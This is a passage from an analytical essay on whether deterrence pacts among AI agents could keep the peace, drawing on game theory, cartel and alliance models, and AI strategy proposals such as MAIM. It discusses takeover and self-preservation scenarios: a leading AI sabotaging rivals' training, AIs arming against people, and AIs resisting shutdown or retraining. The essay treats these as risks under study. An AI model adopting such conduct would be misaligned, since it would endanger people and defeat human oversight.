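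Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed punishment of this kind among firms in a cartel, which each agree to produce less so that the price stays high. The firms can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when someone cheats but also when customers happen to buy less. So they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of rounds and then restrict output again.

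In the resulting equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Every price war follows a chance fall in demand, and every firm knows this. They start the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, each firm could cheat and blame weak demand. The same reasoning applies to a peace pact. If members cancel the punishment whenever an incident looks like an accident, attackers will make their attacks look like accidents. Even a pact that works as designed may therefore always have to punish some innocent members to deter attacks.

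These losses can be large. Green and Porter give an example with figures close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s. A price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend roughly a fifth of their time in price wars although nobody has cheated. Porter also found that such firms do best by restricting output a little less than a monopoly would. Cheating is then less tempting, so shorter or rarer price wars are enough to deter it. The equivalent in a pact would be to forbid only serious attacks and tolerate minor ones.

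Agents sometimes cannot tell an attack from a malfunction, and then punishment may be impossible. *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) studies learning algorithms that share radio channels. If two transmit on the same channel at once, neither message gets through. When the algorithms can detect such collisions, they can use grim trigger to deter one another from selfish play. When each sees only whether its own message got through, a selfish algorithm that always occupies the best channel makes that channel look broken to the rest, so algorithms that abandon broken channels will abandon that one too. Boursier and Perchet proved that in this case no set of strategies can both share the channels efficiently and remove the incentive to be selfish.

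### How long a harsh pact lasts

Even tiny error rates add up. Take a pact of ten agents, and suppose that in each round there is one chance in a thousand that the others wrongly accuse any given member. The chance of at least one false trigger in a round is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. The first false trigger comes after about 100 rounds on average, and by round 70 it is more likely than not to have happened. If a round is a day, that is a little over two months. If it is a second, it is 70 seconds. For an even chance of ten years of daily rounds without a false trigger, the others could wrongly accuse each member no more than about once in 53,000 days.

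What happens next depends on the punishment rule. Suppose every member earns 2 a round in peace and 1 a round in war, that a false trigger puts all of them at war, and that δ is 0.99. Under grim trigger the war never ends. Let F be the 1% chance of a false trigger and V the total value of being at peace now. Then

V = 2 + δ[(1 − F)V + F × 1/(1 − δ)].

The first term is this round's income, and the bracket covers what can follow, either continued peace or permanent war. Solving gives a V of about 150, equivalent to a steady 1.50 a round. Peace without errors would be worth 2 a round and permanent war 1, so the errors remove half the benefit of the pact.

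If the punishment lasts five rounds and peace then returns, the average rises to 1.95. This milder rule still deters attacks in the game with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. An attack gains only 1 and raises the chance of war from 1% to 100%, and a five-round war starting in the next round lowers the attacker's payoff by about 4.6 after discounting. The rule would deter even if members caught only 23% of attacks. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths, assuming that members catch every real attack.

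| Length of punishment | Average income per round | Largest gain from an attack that it deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.99 | 0.97 |
| 5 rounds | 1.95 | 4.6 |
| 12 rounds | 1.90 | 10 |
| 50 rounds | 1.72 | 28 |
| Permanent | 1.50 | 49 |

Once mistakes are possible, each step down the table lowers everyone's income, whereas harsher punishment had no such effect without them. The sensible choice is the shortest punishment that outweighs the most any member could gain by breaking the pact. Permanent punishment is worth the lost income only if that gain is enormous, which it might be for powerful agents.

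The calculation makes the milder rule look better than it is, because it assumes that after five rounds all members stop fighting at the same moment and hold no grudges. If some members think the war was justified and others think it was an unprovoked assault, they may disagree about when it is over.

### How one punishment leads to another

Game theorists have studied the worst case, in which punishment spreads through a whole population. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that agents can keep cooperating with strangers even if each knows only what has happened to itself. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains how. In each round, agents pair up at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, without learning whom they are playing. An agent cooperates until it meets a defection and from then on defects against everybody. Its victims then do the same. An agent knows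 that if it defects first, defection will spread and eventually come back to it through strangers, so it prefers to cooperate if it is patient enough.

A single mistake sets off the same spread of defections. The number of defecting agents can double every round, so a group of ten can all be defecting after four rounds and a group of a thousand after ten. Pei points out that one defection is enough to end cooperation completely.

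Kandori's rule also has a credibility problem. An agent that has just met its first defection may reason that few others have started defecting, and that it could slow the spread by continuing to cooperate. To rule this out, Kandori's proof requires the loss from cooperating with a defector to be very large, and in a big population the required loss is implausibly large.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that contagious punishment need not be so fragile. In one version, all agents see a random number between 0 and 1 at the end of each round. If it is above a set level, they forget the past and go back to cooperating. This amnesty stops a wave of punishment however far it has spread. It also fixes the credibility problem, since an agent has less reason to hold back from punishing when the wave will soon end anyway.

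The more patient the agents are, the more frequent amnesties can be without undermining cooperation. Suppose that, with no amnesties, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.8. If the actual δ is 0.99, cooperation can survive as long as the war has at least a 0.8/0.99, or about 81%, chance of continuing after each round. At that probability, an amnesty comes after about five rounds on average.

Ellison's result holds despite small, independent errors. Pei is more doubtful that it holds when a few agents always defect. After an amnesty, an agent that has met many defections may conclude that its neighbours will always defect and see no point in cooperating again. A pact with one persistently aggressive member could have the same problem, unless the others can identify that member and exclude it from the amnesty.

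Members of a pact know one another, so they have no need to punish strangers, but punishments can still spread among them if a bystander mistakes a punishment for an attack, as with the reputation records discussed earlier. If C wrongly punishes A, D's device may count that as a breach and strike C. Whether the cascade continues depends on how many further punishments each one causes on average. With ten members, each strike has eight bystanders. If each bystander has a 5% chance of misreading the strike as a breach, one false trigger leads to about 1.7 punishments in all and the cascade dies out. At 15%, each punishment causes 1.2 more on average, and the cascade can spread through the whole group.

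Some rules that make punishment more reliable also help errors spread. For example, if D does not punish A because it correctly suspects that A is innocent, D becomes the next target under a pact that treats failure to punish as a breach. The tight commitments of 1914 similarly left governments little room to wait and see.

Poor attribution might sometimes keep a mistaken attack from setting off more attacks. Baliga and colleagues suggest, as a question for later research, that if A hits C by mistake and C can't tell who did it, C may not retaliate. It would be odd to rely on this, because a pact whose members can't identify attackers doesn't deter attacks either.

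Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, calculate how much noise a large population can stand. In their model a joint project always fails if either partner defects, and sometimes fails even if both cooperate. Partners can see each other's record of successes and failures but not who was to blame. The best rule they find is a tolerant form of contagion, in which an agent becomes a permanent defector after a failure only with a certain probability. If the gain from defecting is half the gain from cooperating, their formula gives these upper limits:

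| Honest projects that fail | Meetings in which both partners cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 12% | 0% |

Cooperation declines gradually as more honest projects fail, then collapses once slightly more than 11% of them do. If the gain from defecting equals the gain from cooperating, as it does with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, any noise rules out cooperation. Fixed pairs lose less from the same errors because the damage stays within the pair. Five agents that deal with one another for years are closer to fixed pairs than to this anonymous crowd, but a pact deliberately gives up some of that advantage by involving every agent in a quarrel between two.

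### How artificial agents handle mistakes

In experiments first published in 2023, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. When its opponent defected once and cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It was in effect playing grim trigger without being told to. It became more forgiving when the researchers added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in 2026 also rarely forgave a partner's recent defection.

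Adding a sentence to a prompt is a very easy remedy, but an attacker could exploit it by claiming that its attack was a mistake. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4 could tell an honest error from an excuse.

Designers can instead build tolerance into the agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in 2017 with agents that learned to play simple video games by reinforcement learning. Each agent kept a running total of how much its partner had gained by departing from cooperation, and punished the partner only when the total passed a threshold. The punishment lasted long enough to cancel the gain, and then the agent cooperated again. The agents estimated these gains with neural networks, and without the threshold, small errors in the estimates would have led them to punish loyal partners. However, a partner can cheat by any amount below the threshold, so whoever sets it has to decide how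 much damage to overlook.

Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms learned tolerance on their own because of the accidental price cuts they made during training. This is encouraging for agents that make many small mistakes early on, but agents trained without mistakes would not have the same pressure to learn tolerance.

None of these experiments had a group in which a third agent could mistake a wrongful punishment for a breach, so they do not measure how cascades start or stop. Vaid's large experiments traced how cheating spreads from agent to agent, but not how punishment does. Tests of cascades would also need agents from different developers, since real pact members may misread each other in ways that copies of one model do not. SIPRI noted in 2025 that most safety testing still took place inside single companies, and that no framework required or enabled companies to test their agents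 against one another's.

### Speed

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market fell and recovered so fast that most investors could not react. According to SIPRI, escalating interactions between trading algorithms contributed to the crash, which lasted 15 minutes and cost about $1 trillion. Most of that value returned the same afternoon. US regulators found that an automatic safeguard stopped trading in a key contract for five seconds, and that prices steadied soon after trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

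The flash crash shows that fast automated systems can drive one another into an outcome that none of their owners wanted, and that a very short pause can be enough to break the loop. But in the markets, a central exchange could halt everyone at once, and officials could undo the worst trades afterwards. A pact might have no way to halt all its members at once, and an attack that has destroyed a power station can't be undone.

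The military counterpart is called a flash war. In one version, governments hand military decisions to AI systems they believe are extremely competent. The systems adopt hair-trigger commitments and persuade their governments, in good faith, that this is the safest policy. When something triggers the commitments, either the fighting moves too quickly for people to step in, or leaders leave the machines in charge because they decide that interfering would put their side at a disadvantage. All of this happens without any system disobeying its government or any government knowingly taking a huge risk.

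Leaders could irreversibly delegate major decisions to AI systems that handle crises badly if they judge a system by its success at other tasks, or if rivalry pushes them to deploy it before anyone has tested how it behaves in a crisis. Sceptics find this hard to believe, because an AI good enough to earn that much trust should be able to forecast that its own commitments might start a war, and should warn its owners. That is a reasonable objection to the most dramatic scenarios, but even an accurate forecast wouldn't remove the danger if each side thought that being slower than the other was riskier still.

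SIPRI describes a slower way to reach the same outcome, in which two states deploy AI agents to attack and defend in cyberspace. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive intrusions succeed more often, and the defending agent learns that striking back works better than waiting. Without human oversight, each then gives the other reasons to escalate.

The more often agents in a pact assess one another, the more false triggers they produce. An error rate of one in a thousand per round is harmless if agents assess one another once a year, but disastrous if they do it every second. Faster agents need either far better detectors or a rule that limits how often an alarm can lead to punishment.

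### What the remedies cost

**Delay** gives members time to investigate. If checks during the delay cleared nine out of ten false alarms, average income under permanent punishment would rise from 1.50 to 1.91 a round. Delay only slightly weakens deterrence against a one-time attack. With a δ of 0.99, postponing the punishment by ten rounds reduces its weight by about 10%.

Delaying punishment can leave an attacker better off if the attack continues in the meantime. Suppose the attacker gains 1 in every round until the punishment begins, and members wait five extra rounds before starting a five-round punishment. The attacker gains about 5.9 in total and loses about 4.4. Members could avoid this by helping B defend itself at once and delaying only the punishment of A. Giving B emergency power does little harm if the alarm is false, whereas cutting off A's power may start a war. Delay is also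 of little use against an attack that would disable the punishers before the investigation ends.

Requiring a second detector to confirm an attack can prevent many false accusations while missing relatively few additional attacks. Suppose each detector catches 90% of attacks, wrongly accuses a given member in one round out of a thousand, and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule for punishing | Attacks caught | Average time between false triggers, ten members |
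|---|---|---|
| One detector is enough | 90% | 100 rounds |
| Two detectors must agree | 81% | 100,000 rounds |
| Two out of three must agree | 97% | 33,000 rounds |

Requiring two detectors to agree makes false triggers a thousand times rarer and reduces the attacker's expected punishment by only a tenth. Requiring two out of three to agree produces fewer false triggers than a single detector and a higher expected punishment. These results depend on the detectors failing independently. If a tenth of the false accusations came from a flaw that all the detectors shared, the time between false triggers would fall to about 1,000 rounds. Detectors built on the same AI model, or fed by the same sensors, could easily share flaws, and a skilled framer would try to fool all of them together. An attacker can also prevent confirmation by blinding one detector where two must agree, or two detectors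 where two out of three must agree.

In the example with the telltale code, extra evidence did harm because the victim, deciding afresh each time, became reluctant to act without it. A device with a fixed rule would not change its behavior in this way, but its designers could make the same mistake in advance by requiring proof that attackers can usually avoid leaving.

**A graduated response** begins with a mild penalty, such as suspension from shared services, and becomes harsher if the breaches continue or the evidence improves. A mistaken first step does little damage and is less likely to look like an attack. However, the mild penalty also deters first offences less. If the first penalty is 3, any member can profit from one attack worth more than 3.

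In a model by Baliga and colleagues, giving a victim a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence. The victim may use the milder weapon in doubtful cases where it would previously have used the severe one, and attackers who foresee this become bolder. The model leaves out escalation, which is the main reason for wanting mild responses. Its result is still a reason to tie the severity of the response to the harm done and the strength of the evidence, so that a clear and serious attack immediately draws the most severe response.

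**Forgiveness** can mean ignoring some alarms or ending punishments early. Ignoring half of all alarms at random halves the number of false wars, but also halves an attacker's risk of punishment. Under the five-round rule, average income would rise only from 1.95 to 1.98, while the largest gain the rule deters would fall from 4.6 to 2.3. Better evidence is preferable to random forgiveness because it can reduce false alarms without sparing attackers.

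A shared amnesty does more, because it stops a cascade already under way and gets everyone to stop at the same time. Its drawback is that some real attackers escape punishment early. An attacker that could predict the amnesty would strike just before it, and one that could control the random signal could pardon itself. Members would have to generate the signal jointly, so that no single member could foresee or influence it, and their devices would have to follow the result even while under attack.

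## When one agent could defeat the rest

An amnesty or a five-round punishment only matters if the attacker's opponents survive the attack. In Diplomacy, the patient contract-breaker waited until its opponents could do little to retaliate. Hendrycks concedes that his AI Leviathan is useless once one agent is stronger than all the others combined, but deterrence can fail well before that.

Suppose peace is worth 40 to A, victory over all the others is worth 100 and defeat is worth 0. A does better on average by attacking when its chance of winning exceeds 40%. If that chance is s/(s + m), where s is A's strength and m is the combined strength of the agents that resist, A does better by attacking when s is greater than two-thirds of m. In the table, each of the other agents has a strength of 1.

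| Agents that resist | Strength above which attacking pays | Chance of winning for an attacker of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 20% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 50% |

At a strength of 2.67, A is still much weaker than the other four together and would probably lose, but it would gain enough by winning to make the attack worth the risk. The capacity premise therefore has to be stricter than it first appears. The rest must be strong enough to make an attacker's victory unlikely, and the more the attacker would gain, the less likely its victory must be.

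Unreliable members weaken the pact more than the average number of resisters suggests. If each of the four resists half the time, two resist on average, but A can attack profitably at a strength of 1.06, rather than the 1.33 it would need if exactly two always resisted. The threshold is lower because A sometimes faces one opponent or none, and it needs only one such occasion.

The formula also assumes that strength adds up, as it roughly does with armies. This may not hold for software, because an attack that disables one opponent could disable all four if they run the same faulty program.

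### Whether the others would contain a leader

In a January 2026 essay that he calls highly speculative, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a coalition would probably stop any agent from getting too far ahead. He draws on strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which more land brings more people, research and soldiers, which help a player take more land. A player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually stays ahead, but human opponents anticipate this and join forces against the leader. Similarly, an AI that could defeat any single rival might still lose to several at once.

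The argument depends on a close race, in which the leader cannot improve itself many times over before the others catch up. Millidge leans towards expecting a close race because training a new model commonly took three to six months when he wrote, and chips and electricity take time to obtain. He also thinks self-improvement probably has diminishing returns, because past gains have required ever larger inputs. But this evidence comes from research led by people, and he accepts that AIs might learn to improve themselves without retraining.

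In the five-agent example, a pact deters A only if A's lead is small. Suppose all five agents double their strength at the same steady rate and A is six months ahead. Four opponents deter A only if doubling takes longer than about 4.2 months, and two only if it takes longer than about 14.5 months. If A grows faster than the others, even a pact that starts between equals eventually stops deterring it. With A growing by 10% a month and the rest by 5%, A passes the threshold of 2.67 after 21 months.

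The leader could end the contest sooner with a successful cyberattack, either deleting its rivals' models or planting hidden faults that spoil their training. Millidge thinks computer security generally favours the defender, but suspects that a superintelligence that had finished improving itself would be very good at breaking in. If so, the leader may disable its rivals before his proposed coalition can form.

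Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, study this danger in a draft paper on whether one AI or several will end up in control. In their basic model, the first AI wins if it can prepare an attack before the second has prepared a defence. That happens when

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3, the second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, it has no chance. They tentatively expect attacks to be faster, partly because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find nearly all of them. Heavy investment in defence could reverse this advantage.

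The basic model has no coalition, but a pact could improve the defender's position. Members that had already built defences could share them with a newcomer, so it would not have to start from nothing. However, sharing would make one flaw more likely to expose everyone. It would also not help against an agent that had secretly built up its strength, perhaps underground or in space, because the others would be preparing for a weaker opponent.

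Even if coalitions contain the leader, the result may not be peace. In the games Millidge describes, players usually end up in two evenly matched camps that fight each other continually. This balance of power prevents any one player from taking over, but it doesn't prevent war. He also notes that coalitions form more easily in games than they did in history, because players can talk instantly and care mostly about relative power. AI agents could talk as quickly, but they might want other things and agree to share resources instead of fighting over them.

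### When the coalition turns on a member

A group strong enough to punish any attacker is also strong enough to rob any member. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, show how much trouble this causes. In their model, a country is vulnerable if another country and some of its allies could defeat it along with its remaining allies. A network of alliances is "war-stable" if it meets three conditions:

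- No country is vulnerable.
- No two countries could make another vulnerable by forming a new alliance.
- Every alliance is necessary, so that dropping it would leave both partners vulnerable.

Jackson and Nei prove that, without trade, no network with any alliances meets all three conditions when there are three or more countries. This is true whatever their relative strengths and whether weapons favour attack or defence. If all five agents are allied with one another and four of them could defeat the fifth, the fifth is vulnerable. If no four could defeat the fifth, nobody needs the alliances, and members would drop them because maintaining them takes resources. The only war-stable arrangement has no alliances, and it is stable only if even the weakest country could hold off any two others.

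The countries in the model attack whenever they can win, without considering what their partners might do next, so the theorem does not prove that a pact must collapse. Suppose each of the five agents has 1 unit of resources, and A, B and C overpower D and E without destroying anything. Each winner then has 1.67 units. A and B could next attack C and have 2.5 each. If C foresees this, it should refuse to join the original attack, and without C the other two are outnumbered.

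But C may not know that it will be the victim. If A, B and C are equally likely to be the one left out, each can expect 1.67 units on average, more than it started with. An agent would turn down that gamble only if it valued its survival highly or expected the fighting to destroy a lot. Jackson and Nei call the collective-security equilibrium "in some sense 'weak'" because it holds only if members refuse tempting offers to attack and trust one another to carry out the punishments.

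Trade can make the peace more stable. Suppose two agents could seize 10 from a third and split it equally, but each would lose 6 in trade with the victim. Each would gain 5 and lose 6, so neither would benefit from attacking. A larger coalition would be even less tempted, because each attacker would get a smaller share. Trade also gives agents a reason to keep alliances they do not yet need for defence, and those alliances deter outsiders.

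History is at least consistent with this. By Jackson and Nei's count, the average country had about 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. Wars per pair of countries fell by about 90% after 1960, while trade grew rapidly. Nuclear weapons, rising incomes and the spread of democracy could also have contributed to the decline, and Jackson and Nei acknowledge that these trends do not establish its cause.

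Trade might protect AI agents less well than it protects countries. Conquerors gain little from an economy that depends on skills they cannot seize, but A could run copies of itself on B's chips as soon as it captured them. B would be safer if it supplied something that A could neither seize nor learn to make.

### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

Better information would not remove all of these dangers. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two sides that know everything relevant can still fight, even when a peaceful division would leave both better off, because a side whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to respect that division later.

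Suppose A and B share an income of 1 per round. A war would permanently destroy 20% of the income and give the winner the rest. A would have a 30% chance of winning a war today, but a new model will raise this to 70% starting next round.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 a round. If it waits, A will be able to demand 0.56, the amount A could then expect from a war, which leaves B with 0.44. Even if A offered B the whole income for the current round as compensation, B would average only about 0.50 with a δ of 0.9, so B attacks.

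Both would be better off with a permanent split of 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B than with war, which now gives A only 0.24 on average. But B knows that A would demand more once it was stronger.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance rose by 10 percentage points in each of four rounds, A could give B the whole income during those rounds. B's average would then be about 0.63, enough to keep it from attacking. For very patient agents facing a sudden shift, Powell finds that war is certain when

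Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the growing side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is greater than 0.2.

An advantage from striking first has the same effect. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but whichever attacks first has a 65% chance of winning. Each can expect 0.65 × 0.8, or 0.52, by attacking first, and no division of an income of 1 gives both that much. An agent that chooses to talk gives the other the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift in power.

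Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that large and rapid economic shifts of this kind are "exceedingly rare" among states. AI agents may face them more often, since a new model or data centre could change the balance of power within days.

A pact that forbids only attacks works badly when one agent, A, may grow strong enough to defeat the rest. If B attacks A to prevent this, B has broken the pact, and C, D and E have to punish B for removing a threat to them. They may well prefer to let B finish. A can foresee this, which gives it a reason to hide its growth or attack first.

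### Whether a pact should punish growth

A could avoid war by giving up some of its future power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) extends the standard two-sided model by letting the parties negotiate over the resources that decide a war as well as over the prize. In the basic version, war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. In the example, A could transfer enough chips to B to keep its own chance of winning at 50%. A could then demand only 0.4 a round, leaving B with 0.6, which is more than B could expect from attacking. A would still do better than it would in a war today.

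States have made such deals. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962 before they could change the balance, and in 1987 it and the United States agreed to give up intermediate-range missiles. Offers of restraint can also fail. France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, days before it and Germany went to war.

Chadefaux identifies several obstacles, including domestic politics, third parties and resources that provide both income and military strength. The last two would be serious for AI agents. The chips that make A dangerous also provide its income, and giving some of them to B could leave A vulnerable to D.

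Members could instead write a growth limit into the pact and treat exceeding it as a breach. Hendrycks's Leviathan would similarly act against agents that gather power. A summary of *The Balance of Power*, by Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, distinguishes "system stability", in which no state risks losing its sovereignty, from "resource stability", in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because economies grow at different rates. A pact that bans only attacks is meant to preserve resource stability, but unequal growth can eventually destroy system stability.

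In the five-agent example, members that could count on only two resisters would have to limit each agent to 1.33 times the strength of another. If all four other agents were certain to resist, the limit could be twice as high. In either case, members would have to act before an agent became strong enough to benefit from attacking.

The penalty could provoke the attack. Suppose A has a strength of 2 and the prospect of fighting four opponents deters it. The members then punish its growth so heavily that peace is worth 25 to A instead of 40. Attacking becomes the better choice for A if its chance of winning exceeds 25%, and its chance is 33%. Members would do better to remove the excess strength while leaving A's income mostly intact, or to help the others catch up.

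The pact's members would also have to measure strength, which is harder than noticing an attack because a better algorithm could double what an agent can do with the same chips. And a rule against growth gives weaker members a pretext to hold back a competitor that has built something useful.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for stopping a rival before it becomes too powerful is about states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let another gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Other states would fear domination if the project succeeded and disaster if its builders lost control. They would therefore sabotage the project first, and the threat of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,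 or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

Sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies. Physical strikes and threats against other targets would be last resorts. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the default situation because large data centres are hard to hide or protect. Building them underground would take three to five times as long, and spies could still get in.

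They nevertheless want states to manage the standoff by making clear what they would do at each stage, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI inspectors might check a site and report only whether it followed the rules. The standoff is supposed to allow time for better verification, not to last for decades.

Under MAIM, unlike in a punishment pact, each state acts for itself, promises nothing to the others and strikes before an attack takes place. This addresses the capacity problem, since the saboteurs act while the rival is still weak enough to stop. They also do not need to be identifiable, because the likelihood of sabotage may deter a project's owner who does not know who would carry it out.

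Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists the unmistakable trigger of a nuclear attack among the reasons nuclear deterrence succeeds. AI research, by contrast, advances in small steps, many of them secret. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, makes the related objection that rivals may be unable to see how far a project has progressed.

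Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation, is a usable trigger. They cite projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that threats can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the grid.

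That is a fair answer to the demand for perfect precision, but it works only if automated research is slow enough to notice. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks the decisive stage could take only days or weeks. Vague thresholds would also be dangerous in an automatic pact, because an automatic device needs a precise trigger.

The threat may also be too weak. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, add that a state loses about as much by giving up a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well attempt the project.

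Suppose, as before, that a state gets 40 from staying out of the race and 100 from winning it, and is left with 35 if its project is sabotaged. Racing is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 8%. If sabotage left the state with only 10, the chance would have to be above 33%. To deter a determined rival, saboteurs would have to succeed almost every time or do damage well beyond the project. MIRI warns that broader attacks carry a much greater risk of war.

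Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the approach is useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also point out that a race to superintelligence would create a risk of war whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. These replies make a reasonable case for preparing to sabotage a project, but they are better arguments for slowing a race than for preventing one.

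MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than a model's capabilities, but limiting them would also delay some of the benefits of AI. A pact that limited agents' growth would face the same choice between limits that are easier to monitor and limits that delay fewer benefits.

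Delay could sometimes be enough for the five agents. Setting A's next model back by six months would cancel the six-month lead in the earlier example. But sabotage works best against a project that needs one enormous data centre, and a finished agent might already have copies in many places. The members would also have to agree beforehand to allow such sabotage. Otherwise, A's device would treat it as an attack and strike back.

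## Whom the peace would protect

Even if the five agents overcome all these difficulties and never attack one another, the scope premise can still fail, because only A to E signed the pact. People did not, and neither did weaker AIs that could never punish anyone. A member can also lose its protection if the others vote to treat one of its actions as a breach.

AIs might also form a pact to protect themselves from people. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, describes AIs that pool money for their own police force, which protects ordinary AIs from rogue AIs and rogue humans. Such a force might grow strong enough to fight off a small state, in which case the pact would keep peace among AIs while equipping them for war with people.

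### The same law for everyone

The economist Robin Hanson gives a more hopeful answer in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares a future full of highly capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to obey the law and respect their property, whatever else the locals value. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings among robots with very strange goals, as long as the same law keeps the peace among the robots and between robots and people.

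The blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why robots might keep to one law. It describes law as a very large group's commitment to side with whoever is attacked, which is close to collective security. A majority could abandon the commitment and rob a minority, but somebody would have to organise this, and anyone the organiser approached might report the plot. If each potential partner has a 10% chance of reporting it, a plotter who needs two partners avoids exposure 81% of the time, while one who needs fifty avoids it only 0.5% of the time. A pact of five therefore gives the weak much less of this protection than a society of thousands.

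The post's other reason is precedent. Once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone expects the next attempt to find supporters too, and its victims may include some of the first robbers. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, illustrates this with Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi accepts that they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that nobody else's property would be safe afterwards, and people work and invest less when they expect to lose what they earn. If he is right, even AIs with no use for human workers would have a reason to leave human property alone.

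The protection this gives depends on how much there is to steal. Suppose each of the five agents owns 100, and together they can seize everything people own and share it equally. If they do, each agent risks losing everything in a later robbery.

| Value of human property | Each agent's share | Risk of later losing everything that would deter the robbery |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | above 67% |
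| 50 | 10 | above 9% |
| 5 | 1 | above 1% |

The AIs' fear of being next protects people best once people own little compared with the AIs. At the start people own almost everything, so only a very strong fear would be enough to protect them. Assadi wants to let AIs earn wages and own property so that they come to depend on existing law as they gain power. He concedes that this fails if one AI quickly overtakes all the others, because it would have nobody to fear. In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he guessed that the risk of an outcome such as human extinction would be 5–10% with his proposal and perhaps twice that without it.

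In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) rely on trade instead of precedent. They argue that people and AIs are heading for a prisoner's dilemma. A company will want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI will want to resist. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because a party that had been destroyed couldn't sue for the breach.

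Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs some of the rights that corporations have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a new medicine. Each trade leaves both sides a little better off, and the prospect of many more gives both a reason to keep the peace. Suppose an AI could gain 50 by destroying humanity and earns 2 a round by trading with it. With a δ of 0.98, trading is worth 100 in total, so the AI prefers peace. If people become less useful and the AI earns only 0.5 a round, trading is worth 25 in total, so the AI attacks.

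Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful for a long time because of comparative advantage. An AI that does everything better than people may still hire them for some tasks, because its own time is worth more elsewhere. But the argument holds only while computing power is scarce. Once an extra copy of the AI costs less to run than a person needs to live on, the AI has little reason to hire the person.

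In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the writer David Brin expects that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so he argues that people should get them to compete and inform on one another. Each AI would need a separate identity and a registered home, so that others could hold it responsible. He does not want a central agency to rule them. In *Contemplating artificial intelligence* (2026), he adds that powerful AIs might choose mutual accountability themselves, because open competition has produced more wealth and progress than rule from the top. That gives AIs a reason to stop cheating among themselves, but they may need a separate reward for reporting harm to people.

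### Where the law might stop

European history suggests that strong parties can keep rules among themselves while robbing everyone else. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin to agree on how to claim territory in Africa, without inviting any African government. Although they were rivals, and many were at war with one another by 1914, they divided most of the continent with hardly any fighting among themselves. The seizure of African land gave European landowners little reason to fear losing their own estates.

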